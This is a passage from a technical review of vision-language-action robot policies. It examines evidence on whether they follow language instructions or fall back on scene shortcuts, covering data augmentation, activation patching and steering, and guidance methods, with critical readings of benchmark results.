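1. A vision-language model looks at a moment in a recording and proposes another instruction that the robot could have followed there. Where a robot turned right into a hallway, for example, the alternative might be to go to the door on the left.
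2. The vision-language model also translates the proposal into a simple command, such as "turn left".
3. A small policy that has learned only such simple commands produces a short movement, which the researchers add to the training data with the new instruction.

The simple command *c* gives a lower limit on the information in the new data:

I(*a*; *ℓ* | *o*) ≥ H(*c* | *o*) − H(*c* | *ℓ*, *o*).

The right-hand side is large when the same scene appears with many different commands and each full instruction specifies which command to follow. If four commands are equally common at some point and the instruction always determines which one applies, the actions carry at least 2 bits of information about the instruction.

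Glossop and colleagues produced 86,000 alternative movements for wheeled robots and trained two otherwise identical VLAs, one with these alternatives and one without. They tested both on 27 instructions in hallways, a kitchen and a park, with five trials each. The researchers report that the alternatives raised success by 27% and also that success roughly doubled. If both are right, the 27% must mean percentage points. Success rose even though human judges accepted only about 70% of the sampled alternatives as correct.

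A second experiment, with a robot arm, helps to rule out the possibility that the extra data only improved the robot's general motor skills. The researchers generated 500,000 alternative instructions and movements for the Bridge recordings and compared VLAs trained with and without them. When the scene contained only the objects for the task, the two performed about equally well. When other objects made several tasks possible, the VLA trained with the alternatives succeeded twice as often, while the standard VLA often wavered between tasks. Better motor skills should have helped in both conditions.

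Pretraining still helped. A policy without a vision-language model, trained on the same augmented data, did worse on every type of navigation task and struggled most with complex instructions. Including alternative actions in the data makes the instruction useful for choosing between them, but a network uses the instruction better if it has already learned what the words refer to.

The share of training data from scenes with more than one task also seems to matter. Hou and Zhao added a few alternative tasks, but these barely helped π0.5 when most of the training mixture came from scenes with one task. Some researchers now plan for this problem before recording data. *HapTile* (2026), a dataset for robots with touch sensors, gives every task two possible end states, so that identical starting conditions lead to different movements depending on the instruction.

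### Changing the training objective instead

If a scene always comes with the same instruction, a model cannot learn from those demonstrations what another instruction would require, whatever the training objective. A different objective can only help the model make better use of cases where the scene does not fully determine the instruction, or of knowledge from pretraining or other data. Success with a new objective would therefore show that redundancy in the demonstrations is not an absolute barrier.

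Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, compares what a policy would do with and without the instruction. It adds 64 learned tokens, called *latent action queries*, to the vision-language model, and the action expert receives only the contents of these tokens. A token in this kind of model can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the order of the input controls what information the queries can contain.

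| Branch | Order of the input | What the action expert learns |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only | image, queries, instruction | P(*a* \| *o*), the usual actions in this scene |
| Full | image, instruction, queries | π(*a* \| *o*, *ℓ*), the actions for this instruction in this scene |

Both branches share a vision-language model, but training does not update it using errors in the image-only branch's action predictions. This is meant to stop the model from learning the shortcut. After training, the robot uses only the full branch.

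Training also rewards a high value of the likelihood ratio

log [ π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) / P(*a* | *o*) ] = log P(*ℓ* | *a*, *o*) − log P(*ℓ* | *o*).

The ratio is zero when the instruction does not change an action's probability, and positive when the instruction raises it. Its average over the data is the conditional mutual information. In the mug example, if a policy gives the shelf movement a probability of 5% without the instruction and 90% with it, the ratio on a shelf demonstration is log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits.

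The implementation departs from this formula by using the queries from the image-only branch in place of the action when it estimates P(*ℓ* | *a*, *o*). Those queries depend only on the image, so they cannot contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. The term that LangForce maximizes therefore does not measure how much the actions depend on the instruction, and any improvement it brings may have another explanation.

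LangForce improved performance in SimplerEnv. The baseline succeeded in 55.2% of trials, adding the queries alone raised this to 57.5%, and the complete method reached 66.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from the two branches and the extra training term rather than the change in architecture. However, the four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate or an eggplant in a basket, did not test whether the robot could switch between tasks in one scene.

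A test with a real robot arm addressed that question more directly. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the baseline in 71. Because the scene was the same for all four vegetables, the instruction was already informative in these data, so LangForce may help a policy use informative instructions better. The scores count only completed tasks, so they do not show how many of the baseline's failures involved the wrong vegetable.

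Lian and colleagues also measured directly, on LIBERO-Goal, how poorly each model predicted the correct instruction from the image alone. The negative log-likelihood was 9.47 nats per token for LangForce and 8.51 for the baseline, and they interpret the higher figure as a sign that LangForce does not guess the task from the scene. But a model choosing evenly among ten possible instructions would score only 2.3 nats for the whole instruction. Values this high mainly show that neither model could still predict instruction text well, so they are weak evidence about the vision shortcut.

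BayesVLA, the policy introduced in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, separates vision and language more strictly. The first training stage uses no instructions and produces a policy that proposes actions suited to the scene. The researchers then freeze this part and train additional layers that use the instruction to choose among the proposed actions or adjust them. They usually reserve half of the demonstrations for the second stage so that the new layers cannot simply reproduce what the frozen part has learned.

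The paper's theoretical argument is that the frozen part can no longer improve, so any further reduction in the loss has to come from language. The paper also states that freezing cannot make the instruction more informative, but it can if the frozen part's summary of the image leaves out details that identify the task, because the instruction then has to supply them. This may help explain why freezing could work. However, the first stage trains that summary to predict actions, which favors keeping those details.

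On LIBERO-Object scenes with a modified task, BayesVLA succeeded in 10% of trials, compared with 1% for π0.5 and none for π0 or OpenVLA. The error that Chen and colleagues found in LIBERO-PRO's released code may affect these scores. The differences were larger on the BayesVLA paper's own pick-and-place tasks, where scenes contained several possible targets.

| Success rate (%) | π0 | π0.5 | BayesVLA |
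|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from the training data | 26 | 48 | 84 |
| New objects | 10 | 38 | 56 |

Part of BayesVLA's lead comes from better grasping rather than better instruction following. It uses AnyGrasp, a separate pretrained model, to propose ways of gripping objects, while most of π0.5's failures on the familiar objects came from a misaligned gripper. The researchers therefore tested a version without the grasping stage, which performed slightly worse than π0.5. When they also removed the division between vision and language, performance fell slightly below π0's, and the robot often could not find the right object even among familiar ones. The difference between these two versions is the best evidence that the division helped.

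Ji and colleagues produced a larger effect by training the model to mark which parts of the image belonged to the object named in the instruction, as well as to predict actions. For the marking task, they paired recorded images with alternative instructions but added no demonstrations of the alternatives. On LIBERO-CF, OpenWAM's success rate rose from 5.1% to 65.1%, and its grounding rate from 14.4% to 90.3%.

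The demonstrated actions were as predictable from the scene as before, but a model that ignored the words would now mark the wrong object and increase its total loss. Instructions that are redundant for predicting the demonstrated actions can therefore still be useful in training if something else in the training depends on them. The researchers report separate tests on held-out starting arrangements, so the main score probably comes from scenes and instructions for which the model had seen labels. That score is good evidence that training on actions alone had left an existing skill unused, but weaker evidence about entirely new instructions.

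### When an informative instruction is not enough

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained policies on data in which the instruction mattered from the start. They put five objects on a simulated tabletop and told the robot which one to grasp. If each object is named equally often, the scene leaves about 2.3 bits of uncertainty about which one is the target. They then varied how far each object could be from its usual place. "Full random" in the table means that any object could be anywhere on the tabletop.

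| Policy and placement (100 trials each) | Grasped the named object (%) | Grasped any object (%) | Ended within 5 cm of the named object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, regions of 4 × 6 cm | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, regions of 8 × 12 cm | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| SmolVLA, regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| SmolVLA, full random | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| π0.5, regions of 12 × 16 cm | 10 | 11 | 60 |
| π0.5, full random | 6 | 15 | 16 |

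While each object stayed in its own region, SmolVLA almost always went to the named object. It must have used the instruction, but it could have just learned which word went with which region. When object positions were fully randomized, it rarely reached the named object, and increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations made no meaningful difference.

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies could still grasp objects but could no longer select the right one. The results with full randomization do not support this well, because SmolVLA grasped something in only 12% of those trials. Failure to find any object is at least as large a problem there as choosing the wrong one.

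In another, more informative experiment, they again used the smallest regions but let each object appear in three of the five during training, then tested it in the other two. In the familiar places, SmolVLA grasped the named object in 44% of trials and always ended near it. Since the object could be in any of three places, the policy must have used the image as well as the word. In the new places, it still grasped something in 31% of trials, but never succeeded with the named object and ended near it in only 2%. Choosing at random among the five objects would have produced about six successes.

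Mutual information measures how strongly the actions depend on the words in a given scene, but not whether the robot looks for the object they name. A policy that retrieves a trained movement for each object's name can score as high as one that finds the object by sight. RoboFollow illustrates this limit. Its training scenes did not determine the task, yet π0.5 attempted the correct task much less often when the instructions were new.

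Moving the objects around during training addresses this problem more directly, but it is unclear how much movement is enough. SmolVLA trained with each object in three regions and could not find objects in new regions. Chen and colleagues' π0.5 trained on only four layouts and usually succeeded with new positions. The difference may come from the demonstrations, but it may also come from earlier training or model size, since SmolVLA has 450 million parameters and π0.5 has 3.6 billion.

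## Whether the instruction is lost inside the network or overruled

If a robot picks up the alphabet soup when someone asks for the tomato sauce, the instruction may have been *lost*, meaning that the word "sauce" had no effect on the movement. Or it may have been *overruled*, meaning that the word influenced the arm to move towards the sauce, but the scene had a stronger influence towards the soup. The robot's behavior looks the same either way, but a lost instruction needs new training or a new connection inside the network, while an overruled one may only need more weight.

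One earlier result suggests that instructions are overruled. When Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from LIBERO-CF scenes, the robots completed twice as many of the same requests. But chance may explain some of that gain, so several research groups have looked inside the network.

### Probing and patching

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called its *activations*. *Probing* means training a simple classifier to predict something from these numbers, such as which instruction the robot received. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in that layer, though later layers may not use it.

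*Activation patching* tests for use. The experimenter runs the policy once with a normal instruction and once with a corrupted one. They then repeat the corrupted run but put back one layer's activations from the normal run. The effect of layer *k* is

effect(*k*) = *M*(corrupted run with layer *k* restored) − *M*(corrupted run),

where *M* measures the output, for example the error in the predicted movement. If restoring the layer changes the output, its activations have a causal effect.

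Researchers can also amplify the instruction's influence on the movement. This should make the robot follow the instruction more often if the instruction is being overruled, but should have no effect if it is lost inside the network.

### Information that is present but may not be used

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports more than 420,000 trials on five VLAs and one policy that takes no language input. A probe on π0.5's vision-language part identified the type of prompt with 99.3% accuracy. The researchers conclude that all five VLAs encode the instruction but use it only when the scene leaves the goal unclear.

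The probe's accuracy at telling prompt types apart doesn't establish that the network connects words to objects. The prompt types included a correct instruction, an empty one, a negated one and a request to move slowly, and a network can register that a prompt is empty without connecting "sauce" to a bottle on the table. Yet Grant and colleagues cite this accuracy as evidence that the connection is intact and that the fault lies later, in the action pathway. The probes also identified the task with at least 97.7% accuracy for OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, but in most LIBERO suites the image alone reveals the task.

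In another experiment, the researchers found the 20 dimensions, out of 1,024, that best distinguished the tasks in the last layer of π0.5's action expert, and replaced their values with values from a different task. If those dimensions set the goal, the robot should have switched tasks, but in three of five task pairs it completed the original task every time. This mainly shows that a probe can identify the task from values that do not determine which task the robot performs, although the researchers interpret it as evidence that goals and motor skills are separable.

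SmolVLA is also an exception to the claim that VLAs use the instruction only when the scene is unclear. It succeeded in 89.2% of LIBERO-Object trials with the correct instruction and in none of 500 without one. It evidently needed its usual text even though the scenes in LIBERO-Object almost determine the task.

A negative result can also mislead when the measurement cannot detect the effect. Grant and colleagues found that changing the object's name had no significant effect on where π0.5's gripper finished, and inferred that π0.5 does not use the name to decide where to go. But every LIBERO-Object task ends at the basket, so the gripper's final position would not show whether its target had changed. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead recorded the first grasp and found that a new name usually sent the arm somewhere else.

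### Restoring a goal by editing activations

A different experiment by Grant and colleagues provides the best evidence that instructions reach the action output. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, mostly in LIBERO-Goal scenes, where the robot needs text to know which task to do. They then edited one part of the vision-language pathway so that its activations resembled those produced by the real instruction.

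For π0.5 and SmolVLA, they copied in the average activations from runs with the instruction. For the other three models, they added the average difference between runs with the instruction and runs with the filler.

| Chosen task completed | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
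| Filler, activations edited | 137/150 | 44/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Filler, random edit of matched size | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |

In four of the five models, the edit restored much or nearly all of the lost performance, while a random edit did not. Those activations therefore encode a goal that the rest of the network acts on. Adding a single direction to layer 2 made π0.5 complete the chosen task in 113 of 150 trials. A pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed, so π0.5 seems to read the instruction in its early layers.

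The edit had almost no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, but the real instruction worked in all 30 trials, so the edit's failure does not show that the instruction was lost. OpenVLA-OFT processes text and images together in one stack, so the averaged edit may have been the wrong way to reproduce the signal.

This experiment does not settle whether the scene overrules the instruction, because no other instruction competed with the edited activations. The researchers also took those activations from runs of the same task in the same scene, so the edit could restore only a goal that the policy could already carry out.

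### Which words affect the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, asked which parts of an instruction matter inside the action expert. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations and corrupted the instruction in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
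- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that appears in no LIBERO scene
- deleting the whole instruction

They then patched activations in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and measured how the error in the predicted movement changed. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction, even more strongly to a reversed direction, and much less to rephrasing or to the name of an absent object. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the right one, so the noun's meaning seems to have had little influence in these scenes.

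The effects were strongest in the early layers of GR00T N1.7's action expert, and in the earliest and some later layers of π0.5's. The two models feed text to the action expert differently, which may explain this pattern, but they also differ in many other ways, and Wulff and Cangelosi treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

Much of the analysis relies on *attribution patching*, which estimates a layer's effect from gradients instead of rerunning the network with the layer restored, as exact patching does. When the researchers compared the two methods on selected layers, the correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimate had the wrong sign. The layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are therefore much less reliable, although exact patching also found large effects in its early layers.

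The activations' overall pattern is not a good guide to behavior either. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction barely changed the pattern but had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement.

The study shows that changing the words changes the prediction, but not that the model interprets the words correctly. The researchers measured error against the original demonstration, so the error would grow whether the policy obeyed "right" instead of "left" or was confused by the new word. The policy also never controlled a robot in these tests. Many of the recorded moments probably showed an arm already on its way to the target.

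### When the wording changes but the task does not

An instruction can also reach the action output in a distorted form that the policy handles badly. Yin and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, using reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions. For each rewording, they compared the predicted movement with the movements predicted for all ten original instructions from the same image. The closest match belonged to the correct task in 94.1% of cases for π0.5, 67.5% for VLA-Adapter and 51.6% for SmolVLA. Guessing would give 10%, so much of the meaning survives rewording.

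They then replaced one feature in VLA-Adapter, just before its final action block, with the same feature from a run with the original wording. The success rate rose from 60% to 96%. This shows that the last part of the policy works when it receives the feature produced by the original wording. Yin and Zhang take the result as causal proof that the correct task information survives rewording, but the replacement feature may have supplied information that was lost in the reworded run.

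A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers used eight tasks to estimate 32 directions in the activations that separated reworded instructions from the originals. When they removed those directions while the robot performed the other two tasks, success rose from 55% to 90% over 20 trials. Removing 32 random directions left the difference between the predicted movements almost unchanged. Removing the estimated directions adds no information about the tasks being tested, so the activations must often have already contained the correct task, and the rewording had interfered with its use.

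Translation is more damaging. *When Does Language Matter?* gives π0.5's success rates for nine languages other than English. The last row repeats the scores that Fang and colleagues obtained with a blank instruction.

| π0.5, success rate (%) | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.8 | 98.8 | 93.4 | 97.6 |
| Nine other languages | 67.8–75.4 | 67.8–80.8 | 70.8–77.6 | 11.4–16.8 |
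| Blank | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |

π0.5 did little better with a translated instruction than with no instruction, except on LIBERO-Object. On LIBERO-Goal, where the robot cannot infer missing information from the scene, most of the instruction's meaning was lost by the time the robot acted.

The study also estimates when the instruction matters during a task. At each step *t*, it compares how strongly the predicted action responds to small changes in the text and in the image:

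*r*ₜ = *g*ₜ(text) / *g*ₜ(image),

where each *g* is the average size of the gradient per token. The researchers call steps with a high ratio language-sensitive. The activations produced by translated instructions differ most from the English ones at a small number of steps, and these tend to be the steps with a high ratio.

But the ratio only measures sensitivity to tiny changes in each token's representation, so it doesn't show that the words' meaning determines the action at those steps. It also doesn't account for images usually having many more tokens than instructions. To test the idea, the researchers shifted the activations at language-sensitive steps towards similar ones from English training runs, and reported substantially better performance. That shift may also pull the robot towards a practiced movement, so the improvement doesn't prove that the edit restored the meaning of the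 translated words.

### Replaying another task's activations

Grant and colleagues also recorded activations while a robot performed one task, then inserted them into the action expert when the robot was given the scene and instruction for another. π0.5 moved in the direction of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated trials and completed the instructed task in only 2.6%. When they inserted random activations of the same size instead, the movement matched the recorded task no more often than chance.

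A test with a real UR10e arm gave a similar result. With the recorded activations, the arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm, the arm reached for the object's old place in all 50 trials.

They conclude that π0.5 learns movements tied to fixed coordinates and that the scene determines which one it uses. This is the most serious case of reading too much into an intervention. At every step, they replaced the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with recorded ones, after the network had done nearly all its processing of the image. The recorded activations already contained a movement towards the object's old position, so inserting them is close to replaying recorded commands. Without them, π0.5 reached for the moved object. The experiment shows that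 the last layers carry the movement, but not that π0.5 normally ignores where an object is.

The results for other models depend heavily on the measure. GR00T N1.5's rate of following the recorded task was 57.0% when measured by the direction of the robot's actions and 6.7% when measured by the gripper's velocity.

Results from SmolVLA give some support to a division of labor between the vision-language part and the action expert. Inserting activations into the action expert redirected the robot in 78.6% of trials, compared with 25.6% for the vision-language part. Insertions into the action expert tended to send the arm to the wrong place, while those into the vision-language part tended to make it stall. The vision-language part may therefore supply the goal and the action expert the movement, but stalling is weak evidence about goals.

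### When the image and the instruction disagree

*LA4VLA* tests which input determines the robot's movement. The researchers trained a VLA with about a billion parameters on short movements, each with an instruction that gave a direction, such as "move upward to approach the target". They then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's joint readings the same.

| Image | Movements in the instructed direction (%) |
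|---|---|
| The one recorded with the instruction | 98 |
| None | 63 |
| Another image from the same scene | 66 |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 35 |

Each row covers 100 cases. With the image hidden, the policy did slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the instruction or the joint readings still had some influence. With a conflicting image, the robot went against the instruction in 65 cases. If the image had decided everything, it should have done so in about 98. This suggests that the instruction had a weak effect but was overruled, although the mismatched inputs may also have made the policy behave erratically.

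The test is also ambiguous. The instruction to "move upward to approach the target" normally implies that the target is above the gripper. In the conflicting image the target was presumably below, so the robot could not both move upward and approach it.

### Amplifying the instruction

Counterfactual Action Guidance, a method by Fang and colleagues, offers a more direct test. At each step, one branch predicts a movement from the image and the instruction, and a second predicts one from the image alone. The robot then carries out

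*a* = *a*_uncond + ω(*a*_cond − *a*_uncond),

where *a*_cond is the prediction with the instruction, *a*_uncond is the prediction without it, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. At ω = 1 this is the ordinary policy.

Suppose the soup is on the left and the sauce is on the right. Without an instruction, the policy would move the gripper 4 cm to the left. When someone asks for the sauce, it moves the gripper 1 cm to the left, so the instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the right without reversing it. At ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 4.5 cm and the gripper moves 0.5 cm to the right. At ω = 3, the gripper moves 5 cm to the right, which may be too far. If the instruction made no difference, the shift would be zero at any value of ω.

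The researchers obtained the second branch either by running the same policy with a blank instruction or by training a separate vision-only policy. They used ω = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT.

| Average on LIBERO-CF (%) | No guidance | Blank instruction | Vision-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5: touched the named object | 30.8 | 40.5 | 46.3 |
| π0.5: completed the instructed task | 13.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 |
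| π0.5: completed the training task | 60.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| π0: touched the named object | 28.8 | 31.9 | 37.3 |
| π0: completed the instructed task | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| π0: completed the training task | 45.0 | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: touched the named object | 4.7 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: completed the instructed task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: completed the training task | 78.6 | 76.3 | 41.0 |

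π0.5's results are good evidence of a weak but real signal. With the blank instruction as the second branch, no new training or information was involved, yet the robot touched the named object about a third more often. Its ordinary movements must therefore have contained a shift towards that object, too small to overcome the habit.

In OpenVLA-OFT, the instruction seems more likely to be lost than overruled. Tripling the instruction's effect raised the grounding rate by only 1.1 percentage points. The network can use text, since it depends on instructions in LIBERO-Goal. But training seems to have left the text with almost no influence in scenes where the data showed only one task.

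The separate vision-only policy improved the scores more but makes them harder to interpret, because the two branches are then different networks and guidance amplifies every difference between them, including those unrelated to the instruction. For OpenVLA-OFT, much of the effect was to disrupt the old behavior. Guidance with the separate policy nearly halved the rate at which the robot completed the training task, but raised its success at the instructed task by only 1.7 points.

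Guidance also amplifies whatever effect the words have. If a word only triggers a movement learned in training, guidance strengthens that movement, so the higher grounding rates don't prove that π0.5 was finding the named object by sight.

Image generators commonly learn to work with and without text by training with the text randomly removed. When Fang and colleagues tried this with π0.5 and then applied guidance, the grounding rate was lower than with no guidance, falling from 39.3% to 9.5% on CF-Spatial and from 51.6% to 34.0% on CF-Long. When each scene has only one task, removing the instruction further trains the policy to do that task without an instruction, which strengthens the vision shortcut.

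On a real robot arm, guidance with the vision-only policy raised the grounding rate by 9.4 points and success by 17.2 points on average. The most informative tasks were the ones the robot had no demonstrations of. For putting the cup on the plate, guidance raised success from three trials in ten to eight. For the left cup, the right cup and the basket, the robot failed every trial with or without guidance. Guidance can only amplify a response that the policy already has. It also slows the robot down, because computing each chunk of movements takes about 130 milliseconds instead of 80.

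### Whether editing can do more than a prompt

Guidance made π0.5 carry out requests that it often failed to follow from the prompt alone. Editing activations has had more mixed results. In the filler experiments, the edits rarely worked better than the real instruction.

Grant and colleagues also describe several attempts to steer VLAs in this way. Quanyi Li mixed π0's averaged text activations from two tasks, and the robot chained parts of both into a new one. This is the clearest candidate for behavior beyond the training tasks, but Li found that π0 links object names to the places where the demonstrations put them. The robot may therefore have joined two remembered movements without finding the objects by name.

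Other researchers used editing to change how fast OpenVLA and π0-FAST moved and how high they lifted objects, or which object π0.5 chose when its prompt was empty. A user could request the same object in words, so the π0.5 result doesn't show that editing can do more than a prompt. Control over speed and height is more interesting because Park and colleagues found that VLAs make poor use of written advice about how to move.

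Miao and colleagues raised success on the requested task in three VLAs by shifting one layer's activations towards those from successful runs. Wulff and Cangelosi take this as evidence that the policies encode more about the task than they normally act on. But activations from successful runs may also reflect better motor control, so the gain need not come from the instruction.

### Rebuilding the path from language to action

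If the instruction arrives in a form that the action expert handles badly, a developer could send the instruction by a more stable route. Yin and Zhang encode the instruction with T5, a language model that receives no image, and feed the result into the policy. They then retrain from scratch the part that produces actions. In VLA-Adapter, the original language model still receives the image, but the fixed sentence "perform the task" replaces the instruction.

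| Success on reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions (%) | Original model | T5 added | Redesigned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 46.8 | 47.3 | 70.9 |
| SmolVLA | 4.5 | 13.5 | 49.1 |
| π0.5 | 73.6 | not reported | 75.6 |

Adding T5 alone barely helped VLA-Adapter, so most of its gain came from changing how the instruction reaches the action policy. Hiding the real image from its language model alone raised success to 61.6%. Processing the words together with a changing image seems to have made the model's representation of them less stable.

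For π0.5, the redesign kept the original instruction and added T5 as a supplement. Giving the main vision-language model an instruction for a different task reduced success from 75.6% to 2.9%, while giving only T5 the wrong instruction left success at 74.0%. This is strong causal evidence that π0.5's movements depend on its main language input, at least in LIBERO-Goal. None of these tests involved a new task, so they show better handling of wording but don't show that the robot can override a habit.

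*LA4VLA* changes the training instead. It cuts existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements and gives each a description, such as "lower the object downward toward the target". During pretraining, the policy predicts the movement from the description and the robot's joint readings, without images, so it cannot use the scene as a shortcut. It learns to use images by training on ordinary robot demonstrations.

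Pretraining without images worked better than pretraining on ordinary demonstrations, and mixing the two worked best. Compared with no pretraining, the mixture raised success by 17.8 points on the MetaWorld simulator, 3.4 points on LIBERO and 45.0 points on real tasks. These gains are consistent with language having a stronger effect on the robot's actions, but success on familiar tasks can also rise because the robot moves better. To show that the pretraining improves instruction following, the developers would need to repeat their image-swap test on the pretrained policy or ask it for a different task in a familiar scene.

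## Whether generalization reaches new verbs and new pairings or stops at new objects

Most tests of instruction following change a noun. A robot that can pick up a can needs much the same movement to pick up a sponge, but a new verb can require a new movement. "Rotate the knife" and "put the knife on the plate" both bring the gripper to the knife, but rotating it then takes a turn of the wrist that may not appear in any of the demonstrations. RT-2 gained no new motions from its web data, and Octo succeeded in only 5% of trials with new skills, so a robot may fail on a new verb because it never learned the movement.

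Three kinds of request therefore need separate treatment.

| Kind of request | Example | What the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| New pairing | "Push the tray", after practice at pushing bowls and at putting things on trays | Experience of this action with this object |
| New word for a known movement | "Lift the carrot and place it on the plate", after practice with "put the carrot on the plate" | Experience of this wording |
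| New movement | "Rotate the knife clockwise", after practice at putting it on a plate | Possibly the movement itself |

Missing motor skill is a strong excuse only for failures with new movements.

### BC-Z and the withheld pairings

*BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) was an early large test of new pairings. Its policy, which is not a VLA, uses a pretrained language encoder to turn the instruction into 512 numbers. These adjust an image network that learns from robot recordings. The researchers collected 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks, using two sets of objects that never appeared together. One set was used for 21 tasks with a wide range of actions, such as standing a bottle upright, and the other for 79 tasks, including placing, wiping and stacking.

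They withheld 29 tasks. Four combined objects from the larger family in new ways. The other 25 mixed the two families, so the robot had to put an object into an unfamiliar container or apply an action to an object it had never been paired with. The published scores cover 28 of these tasks, and averaging them by action shows where the robot did well.

| Action | Withheld tasks | Success with one distracting object (%) | Success with four or five (%) |
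|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 14 | 43 | 42 |
| Pick up | 6 | 43 | 38 |
| Push | 3 | 47 | 18 |
| Wipe | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Drag | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 28 | 38 | 32 |

Jang and colleagues report an average success rate of 32%, with at least one success on 24 tasks. That count matches the trials with one distracting object; with four or five, the robot succeeded at least once on 20 tasks. New pairings worked fairly well for carrying objects and badly for wiping with them. Most tasks had only 10 or 20 trials, but the gap between placing and wiping is too large to be explained by noise.

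Even when the arm failed, it usually moved towards the right objects. The most common mistakes happened in the last centimeter, when the gripper didn't close, didn't let go, or released the object just beside its target. This suggests that the model had picked out the right objects from the instruction. But the researchers did not report how often the arm reached the right objects and still failed, so the number of purely physical failures is unknown.

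To find what limits performance on new tasks, they also gave the policy a task number instead of a sentence. On 21 training tasks, it succeeded 42% of the time with the number and 40% with the sentence. They conclude that the bottleneck is the control network, not the encoding of the instruction. This inference is weak, because similar scores on training tasks show only that a sentence identifies a practiced task about as well as a number does. That would also be true if the policy were retrieving trajectories from training.

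### A taxonomy that separates words from behavior

Gao and colleagues built their taxonomy around this problem. They label a change *visual* if it alters the image, *semantic* if it alters the instruction, and *behavioral* if it alters what an expert would do. The three labels combine in seven ways, which the taxonomy divides into 22 finer axes. Rewording a verb is purely semantic. A new action or destination is both semantic and behavioral, and a new object is all three.

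For their main case study, the researchers rebuilt a sink scene from the Bridge recordings and added their own demonstrations of four tasks. "Put carrot on plate" and "put knife on plate" start from one arrangement of objects, while "flip pot upright" and "put plate in sink" start from another, so the robot can't tell from the image which of the two tasks to do. A policy could still use the instruction as a label to choose between them, so the informative results come from the 55 changed conditions, each with five trials per model.

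The table adds up the counts for three VLAs trained on Bridge and the new demonstrations. MiniVLA is a smaller relative of OpenVLA, and the π0 here is a third-party version.

| Successes | OpenVLA | MiniVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Reworded verb, same movement | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Object described by its color | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
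| New destination | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| New action | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| New object | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The policies did worst on new actions, which is consistent with the argument about missing movements. They rotated the knife in one of 15 trials and moved the pot to the left side of the sink in two of 15. New objects were nearly as hard, partly because a ball or a slice of pizza also needs a different grip.

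Rewording the verbs is a more revealing test because the movement stays the same. For the carrot and the knife, "lift" and "place" worked in 25 of 30 trials. For the pot and the plate, similar rewording worked in only 3 of 30, although the same policies had succeeded in 24 of 30 with the original wording, so they could perform the movements but usually failed to when the words changed. The breadth of the earlier training data may explain the difference. Without the new demonstrations, the public version of OpenVLA could place the carrot and the knife fairly reliably, but it rarely flipped the pot and never managed the plate task. The policies had probably learned the pot and plate tasks mainly from 50 new demonstrations per task, all with a single phrasing.

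New destinations show a similar split. The policies put the carrot in the sink in 13 of 15 trials but never put the plate on the counter, so an average for new destinations hides the difference. Across models, success with one kind of purely semantic change was also nearly uncorrelated with success with another (−0.07 on average).

A second case study used a two-armed robot and a much larger private dataset. Gemini Robotics On-Device, a proprietary VLA, coped with instructions translated into another language, while π0 and a diffusion policy failed almost entirely. But the study can't show whether Gemini Robotics On-Device would follow an instruction with a new verb, because none of its seven axes changed the words and the required behavior together.

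### Aiming correctly and failing to act

In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang and colleagues separately record whether the gripper approaches the correct object and whether the robot completes the task. In all their simulated tasks, the robot must put one object on another. Some tasks use objects absent from the Bridge data, some pair familiar objects in unfamiliar ways, such as a carrot on a sponge, and some replace the verb with a rarer expression. Each cell gives the rate of approaching the correct object, then the success rate.

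| Approach / success (%) | Original tasks | New object to move | New pairing | Reworded verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned on Bridge | 99.0 / 47.6 | 93.8 / 49.3 | 93.4 / 39.6 | 88.9 / 38.5 |
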